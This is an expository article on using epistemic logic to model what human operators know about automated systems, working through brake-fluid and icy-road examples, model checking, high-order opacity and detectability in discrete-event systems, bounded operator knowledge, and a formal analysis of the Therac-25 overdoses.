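# Modelling what a human operator knows about an automated system with epistemic logic, and why the models are hard to verify

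## What it means for an operator to know something about a machine

A person who supervises an automated system monitors it mostly through displays, lamps and warning sounds, and its designers must make sure these give her the information she needs. They usually test this with experiments and task analyses, which cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. Epistemic logic, the branch of formal logic that deals with knowledge and belief, allows another kind of test. Designers can use it to write a sentence such as "the pilot knows that the landing gear is down" as a formula with an exact meaning, and a computer can then search a model of the aircraft for a situation in which the formula is false.

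According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the philosopher G.H. von Wright began the formal study of epistemic logic in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) supplied the interpretation that logicians have built on since. Computer scientists began using the logic in the 1980s to reason about networks of processors. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) proposed using it for systems in which one of the agents is human.

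Human-factors researchers already had several terms for what an operator ought to know. Situation awareness is her knowledge of the relevant elements in her surroundings. Mode awareness is her knowledge of the machine's current operating state, and her mental model is what she knows and believes about its components and possible behaviours. Mode confusion occurs when she loses track of the machine's mode. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) traces mode confusion to interfaces that give too little feedback and to operators who misunderstand how the automation works. It cites the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty and the crash of American Airlines Flight 965 as accidents in which the interaction between people and automation played an important role. A logic of knowledge is most directly relevant to missing feedback,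 because it specifies exactly what an operator can conclude from the information in front of her.

### States and histories

Moses and Shamo divide a system into three agents: a human operator h, a machine a (for "automaton") and an environment e, which covers everything else that is relevant. In their example of a speeding driver, the driver is h, the car is a, and e includes the traffic lights and any policeman watching. At each moment, every agent has a local state, which contains all the information available to it. The operator's local state might consist of her instrument readings, and the machine's might consist of its sensor values and current mode. The three local states form a global state, (s_e, s_h, s_a), which describes the whole system at that moment.

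A run is one complete history of the system, represented by a function r that assigns a global state r(m) to each time m = 0, 1, 2, .... A run together with a time, (r, m), is a point, and r_h(m) is the operator's local state at that point. The system is the set R of all runs that can occur. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, model computer networks in the same way and stress the importance of this step. An engineer's assumptions about the machine, such as that the valve closes within a second or that the sensor never fails, remove runs from R, and what an agent knows depends on which runs are left.

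### The possible-worlds definition

Two points (r, m) and (q, n) are indistinguishable to the operator if she has the same local state at both, that is, if r_h(m) = q_h(n). She knows a fact p at some point if p is true at every point that she cannot distinguish from it:

The operator h knows p at time m in run r, written K_h p, if and only if p is true at every point (q, n) of the system R where the operator's local state is the same as it is at (r, m), that is, where q_h(n) = r_h(m).

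Logicians call this the possible-worlds definition, since each indistinguishable point is a way the world might be for all the operator can tell.

Moses and Shamo illustrate an operator's knowledge of a machine with the warning lamp for a car's brake fluid. Suppose that the lamp lights when the fluid falls below a critical level, that a broken lamp stays dark, and that the driver has no other source of information about the fluid. There are four cases, since the fluid may or may not be below the critical level and the lamp may be working or broken.

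| Case | Brake fluid | Lamp | What the driver sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sufficient | working | lamp off |
| 2 | sufficient | broken | lamp off |
| 3 | low | broken | lamp off |
| 4 | low | working | lamp on |

When the lamp is off, the driver could be in case 1, 2 or 3. The fluid is low in case 3, so she never knows that it is sufficient, even when everything works and the reservoir is full. When the lamp is on, only case 4 is possible, so she knows that the fluid is low.

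Now suppose that the engineers rule out lamp failures, and so delete from R every run in which the lamp is broken. A dark lamp then leaves only case 1, so the driver knows that the fluid is sufficient, even though nothing on the dashboard has changed. A claim about what an operator knows therefore depends on the assumptions about failure behind it. Moses and Shamo observe that even when the lamp is perfectly reliable, a driver who sees it off knows only that the fluid level has not yet become critical, and cannot tell whether the fluid is leaking.

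A designer might add a self-test that lights the lamp for two seconds whenever the car starts. This helps only if the driver's local state includes her memory of the test, and even then it rules out only the runs in which the lamp was broken from the start, not those in which it fails on the motorway. The modeller decides what to put into a local state, and Halpern and Moses discuss several options. An agent whose knowledge depends on its complete history never forgets what it knew, but if its knowledge depends only on its current state, it can no longer tell apart different pasts that lead to that state.

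The language has "not" and "and" as well as K, so an analyst can also state how knowledge and facts are related. One such formula, from Moses and Shamo, means that if the fluid is critically low and the driver does not know it, then the lamp is malfunctioning. It is true in all four cases of the table, because case 3 is the only one in which the fluid is low without the driver knowing it, and the lamp is malfunctioning in that case.

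### Introspection, and how belief differs

Several general laws follow from the definition. The knowledge axiom, K_h p → p, means that nobody knows a falsehood. It holds because the actual point is always among those that the operator cannot distinguish from it. Positive introspection, K_h p → K_h K_h p, means that an operator who knows something knows that she knows it. Negative introspection, ¬K_h p → K_h ¬K_h p, means that an operator who does not know something knows that she does not. Both introspection laws hold because points with the same local state have the same set of indistinguishable points, which makes her knowledge identical at all of them. The driver with the dark lamp does not know that the fluid is sufficient in any of cases 1, 2 and 3, so she knows that she does not know it.

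These laws, together with the principle that an agent who knows p and knows that p implies q also knows q, make up the logic S5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy matches each law with a property of the indistinguishability relation. For instance, the knowledge axiom requires every situation to be indistinguishable from itself, and positive introspection requires the relation to be transitive. An analyst who finds one of the laws implausible can therefore drop the matching property and keep the rest.

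Negative introspection is the hardest to accept for a human being. It suits a driver who has studied the wiring diagram and is aware that the lamp might be broken. A driver who has never thought about broken lamps also fails to know that her brake fluid is sufficient, but it would be odd to say she knows that she doesn't know. The definition also makes her logically omniscient, meaning that she knows everything that follows from what she knows. Both idealisations overstate what the operator knows, which affects how far an analyst should trust a result. If a dark lamp is compatible with low fluid, the driver cannot infer the fluid level from the lamp however well she reasons, so a finding that she does not know is fairly safe. A finding that she does know means only that a perfect reasoner could work it out from the information she has.

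Belief needs its own relation. B_h p is true when p holds in every situation that the operator considers possible, and the actual situation need not be one of them. The usual logic of belief, KD45, keeps both introspection laws and replaces the knowledge axiom with the weaker requirement that the operator does not believe both p and its negation. A driver who assumes that her lamp works considers only case 1 possible when the lamp is dark, so in case 3 she wrongly believes that the fluid is sufficient. K_h can express only that she lacks a piece of information in case 3, so describing her mistake requires B_h. Moses and Shamo regard false belief as common in work with automation and want a formalism that can describe interfaces that mislead people.

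### What a machine "knows"

The same definition applies to the machine. K_a p is true when p holds at every point where the machine has the same local state as it does now. Suppose a reliable float sensor in the brake-fluid reservoir sends its reading to the car's computer. In case 3 the computer's state then differs from its state in cases 1 and 2, so the machine knows that the fluid is low. The driver does not, because the information does not reach her.

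Halpern and Moses treat knowledge as something an analyst ascribes to a processor from the outside, based on the information in the processor's state. The processor need not be aware of anything or perform any computation to have this knowledge. Even a processor whose state never changes knows every fact that is true at all points of the system. The definition captures a way of talking that engineers find useful. A network designer will say that a sender that has received an acknowledgement "knows" that the data packet has arrived and so can delete its copy, and the definition specifies exactly when that statement is true. Halpern and Moses do not consider this the only correct definition. They suggest that for some purposes it makes more sense to credit a processor only with facts that appear explicitly in its database.

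### Checking a design by computer

Model checking automatically and exhaustively tests a model of a system. The analyst describes the system as a set of variables with rules for how they change, and writes the desired property as a formula. A program explores every state the model can reach. If the property fails in some state, the program outputs a counterexample, which is a step-by-step path from the start to that state. Bolton and colleagues describe how Campos and Harrison applied the method to a medical syringe pump whose interface has 54 states, to test how a user could get from each state to each of the others. Such an analysis can show that the interface behaves as its designers intended. It cannot show what the user can conclude from what she sees, because it contains no model of her.

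Raimondi's *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification* describes MCMAS, a model checker for systems of several agents. Checking knowledge also requires identifying which reachable global states the operator cannot tell apart. Two states are indistinguishable to her exactly when her local state is the same in both. K_h p is true in a state if p is true in every reachable state in which she has the same local state. For the car, an analyst could check AG(low → K_h low), where AG means "in every reachable state". This formula means that whenever the fluid is low, the driver knows it. If the model allows lamps to break, the check fails, and one counterexample is a history in which the lamp breaks, the fluid drains away and the dashboard stays dark.

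Model checking becomes harder as the number of states grows. A model with n on-off components can have 2^n states, which is 1,024 for ten components and over a billion for thirty, and each additional component doubles the number. Engineers call this exponential growth the state explosion problem. Compact encodings and abstractions allow larger models to be checked, but Bolton and colleagues conclude that the problem still restricts the size of the systems that model checking can handle. The main alternative is theorem proving, in which an expert guides a proof with the help of software. This method does not depend on enumerating states, but it takes a great deal of skilled work. Neither method helps if the model misrepresents the real system.

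A problem that takes exponential time to solve is usually intractable in practice, because the algorithm may not finish within anyone's lifetime. An undecidable problem is worse, because no algorithm gives the correct answer for every input, however much time and memory it has. The standard example is the halting problem, which Alan Turing analysed in 1936: no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. People can still settle many individual cases. If a system has finitely many states, a computer can search all of them. But if the operator remembers everything she has ever seen, there is no upper limit on the number of her local states, and a search through finitely many states is no longer enough.

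### What existing models of operators cover

In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) examine how well current models of human operators would work for verifying future aircraft, including single-pilot airliners. They distinguish automation, which performs a limited set of tasks in a limited set of environments, from autonomy, in which the machine must perceive and decide for itself. With autonomous machines, they argue, engineers need to reason about what the human and the machine know, and about what each knows of the other's knowledge. They recommend epistemic logic for this but identify two obstacles. The first is that it is difficult to describe the operator's knowledge declaratively, by stating what she knows rather than building a procedure that produces the knowledge. The second is that a useful language would have to combine knowledge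 with time and probability, which they judge leads to intractable verification problems. They offer no theorem for this second claim, and "intractable" could mean either that the problems are slow to solve or that they are impossible to solve.

Their table of formal models shows that few researchers had combined these features. Some of its 12 rows cover several papers. Five rows handle timing, and one of them, a model of erroneous task behaviour by Bolton, Zheng and Kang, also handles probability. Three rows handle the human's knowledge or belief: a model of information flow among several people by Masci and colleagues, a logic with degrees of belief by Primiero, Raimondi and Rungta, and a logic of pilot error by Ahrenbach and Goodloe. None of these three handles timing or probability.

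The count depends on strict definitions. Wang and Pinto credit a model with timing only if its creators verified non-trivial properties about time, so using a temporal logic is not enough. Primiero and colleagues use a logic with temporal operators, and their degrees of belief are at least related to probability, but their row has a "no" for both timing and probability. The row for mode confusion, which covers work by Rushby and by Degani and Heymann, has a "no" for knowledge and belief, although Wang and Pinto describe that work as modelling what state the operator thinks the machine is in. With looser definitions, a reader could therefore find partial combinations in the table. Wang and Pinto suggest that few people have used epistemic logic for human operators because the modelling tools are not intuitive for domain experts, few verification tools support both knowledge and time, and logical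 omniscience is an unrealistic assumption for humans.

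## Representing what the operator knows about the machine's knowledge

An operator deciding whether to rely on a machine often needs to know how well informed the machine is. The formula K_h K_a p, "the operator knows that the machine knows p", expresses one form of this knowledge. Moses and Shamo note that their language contains such formulas but do not pursue them. Wang and Pinto recommend epistemic logic partly because such formulas are needed. The definition of knowledge already covers them, because K_a p is true at some points and false at others, just like "the brake fluid is low", so K_h can be applied to it.

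### The icy road

Suppose a car has a sensor for ice. The road is icy or dry, and the sensor works or has failed, which gives four possible worlds. A working sensor always sends the correct reading, "icy" or "dry", to the car's computer, and a failed sensor sends nothing. The machine therefore has three possible local states, and only the one without a reading leaves it uncertain about the road.

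| World | Reading | Worlds the machine cannot rule out | Machine knows that the road is icy | Machine knows whether the road is icy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| icy/working | "icy" | icy/working | yes | yes |
| dry/working | "dry" | dry/working | no | yes |
| icy/failed | none | icy/failed, dry/failed | no | no |
| dry/failed | none | icy/failed, dry/failed | no | no |

The last column uses the notion of knowing whether. An agent knows whether p is true if it knows p or knows not-p. For the machine, this is K_a icy ∨ K_a ¬icy, or Kw_a icy for short.

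An analyst evaluates a nested formula from the inside out. She first finds the worlds where the inner formula is true, marked "yes" in the table. Then she checks whether the inner formula is true in every world that the driver cannot tell apart from the actual one.

Suppose the road is icy, the sensor works, and the driver cannot see the ice. A dashboard lamp is lit exactly when the sensor works, so the lit lamp leaves her with two possible worlds, icy/working and dry/working. Kw_a icy is true in both, so K_h Kw_a icy is true, meaning she knows that the machine knows whether the road is icy. She does not know whether it is icy herself, because the road is icy in one world and dry in the other. K_h K_a icy is also false, because in dry/working the machine knows that the road is dry.

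K_h K_a icy had to be false here, because K_h K_a p → K_h p is a general law. If the machine knows p in every world that the operator considers possible, then p is true in all of those worlds, since nobody can know a falsehood. When people say that a driver "knows that the car knows about the road", they usually mean K_h Kw_a icy, which says that she knows the car knows whether the road is icy. An analyst who writes K_h K_a icy instead has specified a display that must also show her that the road is icy.

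If the lamp instead shows only that the power is on, it is lit in all four worlds, so the driver can't rule any of them out. Kw_a icy is false in the two worlds with a failed sensor, so K_h Kw_a icy is false. The machine knows as much as before, but the driver no longer knows whether the machine knows if the road is icy.

The sensor lamp also helps when it is unlit, because the driver is then left with icy/failed and dry/failed and knows that the machine does not know the state of the road. With this lamp she always knows whether the machine knows, so K_h Kw_a icy ∨ K_h ¬Kw_a icy is true in all four worlds, whereas with the power lamp it is true in none.

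Two more set-ups help separate the notions. In one, the driver sees the ice through the windscreen but has no information about the sensor. In the other, she cannot see the ice, but a warning lights up exactly when the computer has the reading "icy". The next table compares all four set-ups when the road is icy and the sensor works.

| What the driver sees | Knows that the road is icy | Knows that the machine knows it is icy | Knows whether the machine knows the state of the road |
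|---|---|---|---|
| sensor lamp lit | no | no | yes |
| power lamp lit | no | no | no |
| the ice itself | yes | no | no |
| ice warning lit | yes | yes | yes |

The ice warning looks like the best design only while it is lit. When it is off, the road could be dry and the sensor working, or the sensor could have failed on a dry or icy road. The driver then knows that the machine does not know the road to be icy, but she cannot tell whether the road is dry or the sensor has failed.

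Representing false beliefs about the machine requires the belief operator B_h. Suppose the road is icy and the sensor has failed, but the driver takes the lit power lamp as proof that the sensor works. She considers only icy/working and dry/working possible, so B_h Kw_a icy is true although the machine has no reading. She is wrong about the machine but undecided about the road. If the car also has the ice warning, and it is dark, she will rule out icy/working too. That leaves only dry/working, so her false belief about what the machine knows leads her to believe, also falsely, that the road is dry.

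### What the machine knows about the driver, and common knowledge

The reverse direction, K_a K_h p, matters when the machine's actions should depend on what the operator has noticed. A car might brake by itself only if the driver is unaware of the ice. Suppose the bulb of the ice warning can burn out and the computer cannot detect this. When the road is icy and everything works, the driver sees the warning, so K_h icy and K_h K_a icy are true. But K_a K_h icy is false, because the computer's local state would be the same if the bulb had burned out and the driver had seen nothing.

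A button for acknowledging the warning can close this gap. If the driver presses it only after seeing the warning, and every press reaches the computer, then a press makes K_a K_h icy true. If a press might not register, the driver cannot be sure that it did, so K_h K_a K_h icy is false. The designer could add a second lamp to confirm the press, but then the computer would not know whether that lamp lit up. Each confirmation establishes only one more level of knowledge.

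A fact is common knowledge between the driver and the machine if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. An equivalent definition, which is easier to check, uses chains of worlds. A chain starts at the actual world and can have any number of steps, each to a world that either the driver or the machine cannot distinguish from the one before. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every world that such a chain can reach. With the sensor lamp lit, a chain that starts in icy/working can reach dry/working but never a world with a failed sensor, so it is common knowledge that the sensor works and that the machine knows whether the road is icy. With the power lamp, the chain can reach all four worlds, so neither fact is common knowledge.

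Halpern and Moses proved that agents cannot create common knowledge by exchanging messages if any message may fail to arrive. In the ice example, suppose that the warning and its confirmations make n messages in a row that have arrived. The sender of the nth has had no reply, so cannot distinguish this history from one in which only n − 1 arrived. Repeating this step eventually leads to a history in which even the first warning failed to arrive. In that history the driver has no information about the ice, so cannot distinguish it from one in which the road is dry. The ice therefore never becomes common knowledge, however many confirmations are sent and even if they all arrive.

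Halpern and Moses also showed that uncertainty about how long a message takes can prevent common knowledge. Engineers can avoid the problem by assuming perfectly reliable and instantaneous signals, but often they don't need common knowledge. A machine that must know whether its warning got through needs only K_a K_h p (the machine knows that the human knows p), and people lose track of much deeper nesting.

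### Two observers of one system

The icy road example covers a single moment, but a real operator gathers information over time. Control engineers study this with discrete-event systems, which move between states when events occur. An observer sees only some of the events. From these she can work out a state estimate, the set of states the system might currently be in. In *Do What You Know*, Ritsuka and Rudie (2021) apply the possible-worlds definition to supervisors that jointly control such a system. Two sequences of events are indistinguishable to a supervisor if it observes the same events in both.

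Most of this research concerns what a single observer can find out. Yin (2026), in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, contrasts diagnosability with opacity. A system is diagnosable if the observer always finds out about a fault within a limited time after it occurs. It is opaque if an outside observer, the "intruder", can never be certain about a secret, such as whether the system is in a particular state. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) express both properties with a knowledge operator. In their version of opacity, the observer never knows that the secret event has occurred, though she may sometimes know that it hasn't.

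Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems*, add a "high-level" observer who tries to infer what the first, "low-level" observer knows. For human supervision, the machine would be the low-level observer and the operator the high-level one. The high-level observer has a complete model of the system and knows which events the low-level observer can see, but each may see events that the other misses.

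Cui and colleagues define the low-level observer's knowledge as a yes-or-no function of its state estimate. In their main example, distinguishability, the analyst lists the pairs of states that the low-level observer has to tell apart, and the observer succeeds if its estimate contains no listed pair. For the icy road, the list would pair every icy world with every dry one. The machine succeeds when it has a reading, which narrows its estimate to a single world, and fails without one, because its estimate then contains both icy/failed and dry/failed. Success here is equivalent to Kw_a icy.

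The high-level observer then has one of three verdicts on the low-level observer:

- "yes", if the low-level observer succeeds after every sequence of events that fits what she has seen;
- "no", if it fails after every such sequence;
- "unsure", if it succeeds after some and fails after others.

The driver's verdict is "yes" or "no" with the sensor lamp and always "unsure" with the power lamp. An epistemic property combines a quantifier ("for all sequences" or "for some sequence"), a status of the low-level observer and a verdict of the high-level observer. This gives twelve patterns, but Cui and colleagues discard four as contradictory. For example, nobody can be certain that the low-level observer fails when it succeeds.

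The pattern they began with is high-order opacity, which Cui, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *You Don't Know What I Know*, introduced for problems of secrecy. They describe an investor who has learned enough about a stock to buy it and wants to keep a rival from finding out that he has. The definition is:

A system is high-order opaque if, for every sequence s after which the low-level observer succeeds, some sequence t after which the low-level observer fails looks the same as s to the high-level observer.

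In other words, K_h Kw_a p is never true. Ordinary opacity is the special case in which the low-level observer sees every event and the analyst pairs each non-secret state with itself. The observer can never distinguish a state from itself, so it "succeeds" only in secret states, and hiding its success means hiding the secret.

The car with the power lamp is high-order opaque, since each world with a working sensor looks to the driver like one with a failed sensor. This opacity protects an investor from his rival, but it is a defect in a dashboard. A supervisor needs the property that Cui and colleagues call high-order detectability. Any two sequences that look the same to the high-level observer must leave the low-level observer with the same status, so that the high-level observer always knows whether the low-level observer knows. They illustrate this with a robot that transmits only when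 it is certain of having reception, and a station that saves energy by switching on its receiver only when it is certain that the robot is ready. Without high-order detectability, the station could miss a message.

A system can lack both high-order opacity and high-order detectability. In another example, a central station sends commands to a robot only when the station is certain that the robot has reception. The station has sensors at the bridges and the red checkpoints, and an intruder has sensors at the bridges and the blue checkpoints. If the robot crosses a bridge straight into an area with reception, the station and the intruder both detect the crossing. The intruder then knows that the station is certain, which violates high-order opacity. The robot can also take a longer route past a red checkpoint, a blue one, a bridge and another red one, after which the station is again certain.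 The intruder detects only the blue checkpoint and the bridge, which also fit a different route that would have left the station in doubt. The intruder therefore can't tell whether the station is certain, which violates high-order detectability.

### How the construction works

A small system with eight states, numbered 0 to 7, shows how Cui and colleagues compute the verdicts. The system can take two paths from state 0. On one, the events a, b, b, a lead through states 1, 3 and 5 to state 7, where event d can repeat forever. On the other, c and b lead through state 2 to state 4, and each d after that switches the system between states 4 and 6. The low-level observer sees b and d and has to identify the exact state. The high-level observer sees a and b.

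The construction begins with a "knowledge recogniser", which tracks the system's state alongside the low-level observer's estimate of it. After the events a, b, b, a, the system is in state 7. The low-level observer has seen only b, b, which also fits state 5, so the recogniser is in the combined state (7, {5, 7}). This counts as a failure because the estimate has two members. If d then occurs, the low-level observer can exclude state 5, and the recogniser moves to (7, {7}), which counts as a success.

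A "double-estimator" then applies the same idea to the recogniser, computing the set of recogniser states that fit what the high-level observer has seen. After a, b, b, a, this set is {(7, {5, 7}), (7, {7})}, because she cannot see whether d has occurred. The set contains a failure and a success, so she cannot tell which has occurred, but she does know that the system is in state 7. Cui and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that high-order opacity allows an intruder to know a fact without knowing whether the user knows it. The driver who sees the ice but has no information about her sensor is in the same position.

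Finally, a program inspects every set that the double-estimator can reach. Of the six sets in the example, four contain only failures and two are mixed. The system is high-order opaque because no set contains only successes, but it is not high-order detectable because two sets are mixed. The method terminates even though both observers remember every event they have seen, because all their possible histories lead to a finite number of estimates.

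That finite number can be enormous. For a system with n states, the recogniser has up to n·2^n states, one for each combination of a state and an estimate. The double-estimator works with sets of these, so it has up to 2^(n·2^n) states, a limit that grows doubly exponentially with n. For n = 8, the limits are 2,048 and 2^2048, but the example reaches only 10 and 6. Cui and colleagues (2022) cite empirical work in which this explosion often does not occur. Yin is more cautious, and says that how much computation such checks need in practice is still poorly understood and that the field lacks standard benchmarks.

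### Cheaper checks

Some properties, such as high-order detectability, can be checked without the full construction. This property fails exactly when two sequences look the same to the high-level observer but the low-level observer succeeds after one and fails after the other. Checking it only requires running two copies of the recogniser in parallel, on sequences that look the same to the high-level observer, and searching for such a mismatch. Cui and colleagues call this pair a twin-estimator. It has at most (n·2^n)² states, about 4.2 million for n = 8, so the growth is singly exponential. Their definition of high-order detectability requires the high-level observer's verdict to be "yes" after every success and "no" after every failure. A single mismatch violates both requirements, so each implies the other and one search is sufficient. The property an operator needs for supervision is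 therefore among those that take less computation to check.

High-order opacity also has a shortcut when the low-level observer's task is to distinguish listed pairs of states. The high-level observer is certain that the low-level observer succeeds exactly when none of its possible estimates contains a listed pair. She can therefore pool all the pairs it might be confusing, without recording which pairs belong to the same estimate. The 2024 version of this "state-pair-estimator" stores each pair with a possible actual state of the system and has up to 2^(n³) states. Pooling does not work for certainty about failure, which requires every possible estimate to contain a listed pair, because the pool does not show whether each estimate does. For that question, Cui and colleagues offer only the doubly exponential method.

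Cui and colleagues also claim in their 2022 paper that checking high-order opacity is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the input. It is at least that hard because ordinary opacity, a special case, is already PSPACE-complete. To show that polynomial memory is enough, they cite only the singly exponential running time of their algorithm, which is not sufficient because an algorithm can use exponential memory in exponential time. A search can fill this gap by generating the sets of the state-pair-estimator one at a time and keeping only the current one, which takes at most n³ bits. The search may take exponentially long, but it needs only polynomial memory.

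### Delays and past states

The checks so far concern what the operator knows at the present moment, but an operator may only need to find out within a reasonable time. Cui and colleagues study a case where an intruder discovers that the system has passed through a secret state, and the user must learn of the discovery within a bounded number of further observations. The check again uses the twin-estimator, but a momentary mismatch between the two copies is now harmless. The program searches for a loop in which the intruder has made the discovery in one copy but not the other while the user keeps receiving observations. If such a loop exists, the user can remain in doubt for as long as the system stays in it.

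A machine that is uncertain of a system's state may be able to work it out later from subsequent events. In *Order-2 bygone-state opacity of labeled finite-state automata*, Zhang (2026) examines whether a second observer can ever be sure that the first has determined a present or past state. Zhang combines an estimator that runs forwards from the initial state with one that runs backwards from the latest observation, then builds both again from the second observer's point of view. The method takes doubly exponential time, but this is an upper bound, so a faster method may exist. With a single observer, the corresponding problem is PSPACE-complete.

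All these methods handle one observer's knowledge of one other observer. Cui and colleagues leave longer chains, such as what one agent knows about a second agent's knowledge of a third, to future work. The methods also only check finished designs. Producing a design can be much harder, even when the specification contains no nested knowledge. For example, a controller may have to keep a system opaque to an intruder when each sees events that the other misses. Yin reports that in nearly two decades nobody has determined whether an algorithm can always decide if such a controller exists.

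## Limited human reasoning and the Therac-25 analysis

The methods for checking nested knowledge assume that both observers draw every conclusion their observations allow, but real operators don't. An operator's panel may show everything she needs to infer p, and if she fails to infer it, K_h p is still true even though she is unaware that p. Moses and Shamo therefore define a weaker kind of knowledge for human operators. They apply it to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

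### Logical omniscience

Suppose an operator supervises a water tank. The gauges show 500 litres a minute flowing in and 210, 145 and 130 litres a minute flowing out through three pipes, while the level stays constant. The outflows total 485 litres a minute, so the tank must be leaking 15 litres a minute. If the gauges are reliable, the tank leaks at every point where they show these readings. Under the possible-worlds definition, the operator therefore knows about the leak as soon as the readings appear, even if she never adds up the outflows.

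Under logical omniscience, the modelled operator also knows every other conclusion that follows from the facts she knows, however remote, because it is true in every possible world where those facts are true. Kubono (2024), in *Logic of Awareness for Nested Knowledge*, traces the problem to rules that epistemic logic inherited from the logic of necessity, including one under which an agent knows every logically valid formula. Moses and Shamo mention Konolige's observation that a chess player with unlimited reasoning ability would know the outcome of a match right after the first move.

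A designer could approve a bad panel. A model checker would confirm that the operator knows about the leak whenever there is one, yet the basement could flood while she looks at correct readings.

### Three tiers of knowledge

Moses and Shamo replace the possible-worlds definition with a short procedure. It starts from the operator's local state l and produces a list of what she knows:

1. A function f_h picks out her explicit knowledge, the basic facts that she reads directly off the displays.
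2. A function a_h adds her automatic knowledge, the conclusions that take her almost no effort, such as which of two displayed numbers is larger. It only ever adds facts to the list.
3. A fixed set of rules, D_h, represents the inferences in her mental model. Each rule has the form p₁ ∧ ... ∧ p_k ⇒ K̂_h φ. If p₁ to p_k are all among her explicit and automatic knowledge, the procedure adds φ to what she knows.

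The formula K̂_h φ means that the operator "boundedly" knows φ. It is true at a point exactly when the procedure produces φ from her local state there. Moses and Shamo call the three components her epistemic setup, Θ_h = (f_h, a_h, D_h), and write the calculation as Θ_h(l) = d_h(a_h(f_h(l))), where d_h applies the rules.

In their example, a pilot is about to land. Her indicators show that the flaps are not fully extended and that the landing gear is up, so both facts are explicit knowledge. She concludes automatically that the aircraft is not configured for landing. She knows from her training that an aircraft on final approach must have full flaps and its gear down and locked, and from this she deduces that she has to abandon the approach and climb away.

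The rules run only once, so the conclusion of one rule cannot trigger another. Moses and Shamo chose this limit because an operator who controls a moving system has no time for long chains of reasoning. Suppose the tank operator has one rule that goes from the readings to "there is a leak" and another from "there is a leak" to "shut off the inflow". In this model she concludes that there is a leak but does not shut off the inflow. For her to do so, the analyst must add a rule that goes directly from the readings to "shut off the inflow". The verdict on a design can therefore depend on how the analyst divides the operator's expertise into rules.

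Bounded knowledge lacks most of the laws that hold for K_h. An operator can boundedly know p and q without boundedly knowing "p and q", because she may have no rule that combines them. Her conclusions can be false and can even contradict each other. Moses and Shamo still idealise her in other ways, assuming that she perceives every display correctly and that all her rules take effect the instant she enters a local state.

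### Soundness, adequacy and what training can do

Since bounded knowledge can be false, Moses and Shamo need a test for whether it is good enough for supervision. Their test has two parts, soundness and adequacy. A system is sound if it meets these conditions:

- at every point, all of the operator's explicit and automatic knowledge is true;
- for every rule p₁ ∧ ... ∧ p_k ⇒ K̂_h φ in D_h, φ is true at every point where p₁ to p_k are all true.

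The car with the unreliable brake-fluid lamp fails the test if the driver takes a dark lamp to mean that there is enough fluid, because that belief is false when the fluid is low and the lamp is broken.

To check whether a system is adequate, the analyst first defines a proposition p_bad, "the current behaviour of the system is not acceptable". What counts as unacceptable depends on the application. Moses and Shamo, for example, treat a badly configured aircraft on final approach as acceptable as long as the pilot can still climb away. A system is adequate if it is sound and p_bad → K̂_h p_bad is true at every point, meaning that the operator recognises every bad state. Without the soundness requirement, a system whose operator always thought something was wrong would count as adequate.

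In their example of inadequacy, a cost-cutting designer gives the pilot a single "wheels up" indicator, reasoning that wheels are either up or down. When the indicator goes out, the wheels may be locked in position or still moving. The reading is true, but the pilot cannot tell whether it is safe to land.

The central theorem connects the two kinds of knowledge:

In a sound system, if K̂_h φ is true at a point, then K_h φ is also true there.

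To prove this, suppose the operator boundedly knows φ at some point, and take any point she cannot distinguish from it. Her local state is the same at both points, so she has the same explicit and automatic knowledge and the same rules apply. If φ is explicit or automatic knowledge, it is true at the second point by the first soundness condition. If φ comes from a rule, the rule's premises are true at the second point by the first condition, and so φ is true there by the second condition. In both cases φ is true at every point she cannot distinguish from the first, which is the definition of K_h φ.

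The theorem also implies that an operator in a sound system cannot boundedly know anything that a perfect reasoner could not know from the display. Suppose a model checker finds a point where p_bad is true and K_h p_bad is false. Then p_bad must be false at some other point that the operator cannot distinguish from the first. Training can give the operator new automatic conclusions and new rules, but any rule that led the operator to conclude p_bad at the first point would do the same at the second, and would therefore be unsound. Moses and Shamo conclude that such a design is fundamentally flawed and has to change, perhaps by giving the operator more information.

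The water tank needs a different remedy. K_h leak is true and K̂_h leak is false, because the panel contains the information but the operator does not add up the outflows. Training could help her, as could a gauge for total outflow, which would leave her two numbers to compare. An analyst who calculates both kinds of knowledge can tell a panel that lacks information from one that requires too much reasoning.

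The claim that no training can help holds only for a fixed set of runs and fixed local states. Training that changes what the operator does removes runs from the system, and training that teaches her to remember something she used to forget enlarges her local state. The analyst has to repeat the check after either change.

### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the computer-controlled Therac-25 massively overdosed six people. In two of these accidents, the operator finished entering the treatment data, then went back to change some values. She made the changes and returned to the end of the form so quickly that the machine did not register the changes. The screen displayed the new values, but the machine treated the patient according to the old ones.

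Moses and Shamo model the accident with two agents, the operator h and the machine a. They leave out the environment because the machine is deterministic, and they assume that the machine works as designed. The operator's local state consists of two items on the screen: the status of data entry ("none", "initial data complete" or "modified data complete") and the status of the system ("not ready", "ready" or "treating"). The machine's local state records whether it has data, whether it has registered a modification, and its own status. At each step the operator can enter data, modify them, start the treatment or do nothing, and the machine can process data, treat or do nothing.

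The proof compares two runs:

| Step | Run r | Run r′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator enters data | operator enters data |
| 2 | operator edits the data while the machine processes the original version | machine processes the original version |
| 3 | operator starts treatment | operator edits the data |
| 4 | | machine processes the edited version |
| 5 | | operator starts treatment |
| Final screen | modified data complete, treating | modified data complete, treating |
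| Dose | follows the original data | follows the edited data |

Here p_bad means that the operator has modified the data, the machine has not processed the modification, and the machine is treating. (Moses and Shamo's formula omits the first condition, which would make every treatment without an edit count as bad, but their verbal explanation includes it.) p_bad is true at the end of r and false at the end of r′. The operator's local state is the same at both points, so at the end of r she does not know p_bad even in the possible-worlds sense. By the theorem, she cannot boundedly know it under any sound setup, so no setup for this design can be adequate.

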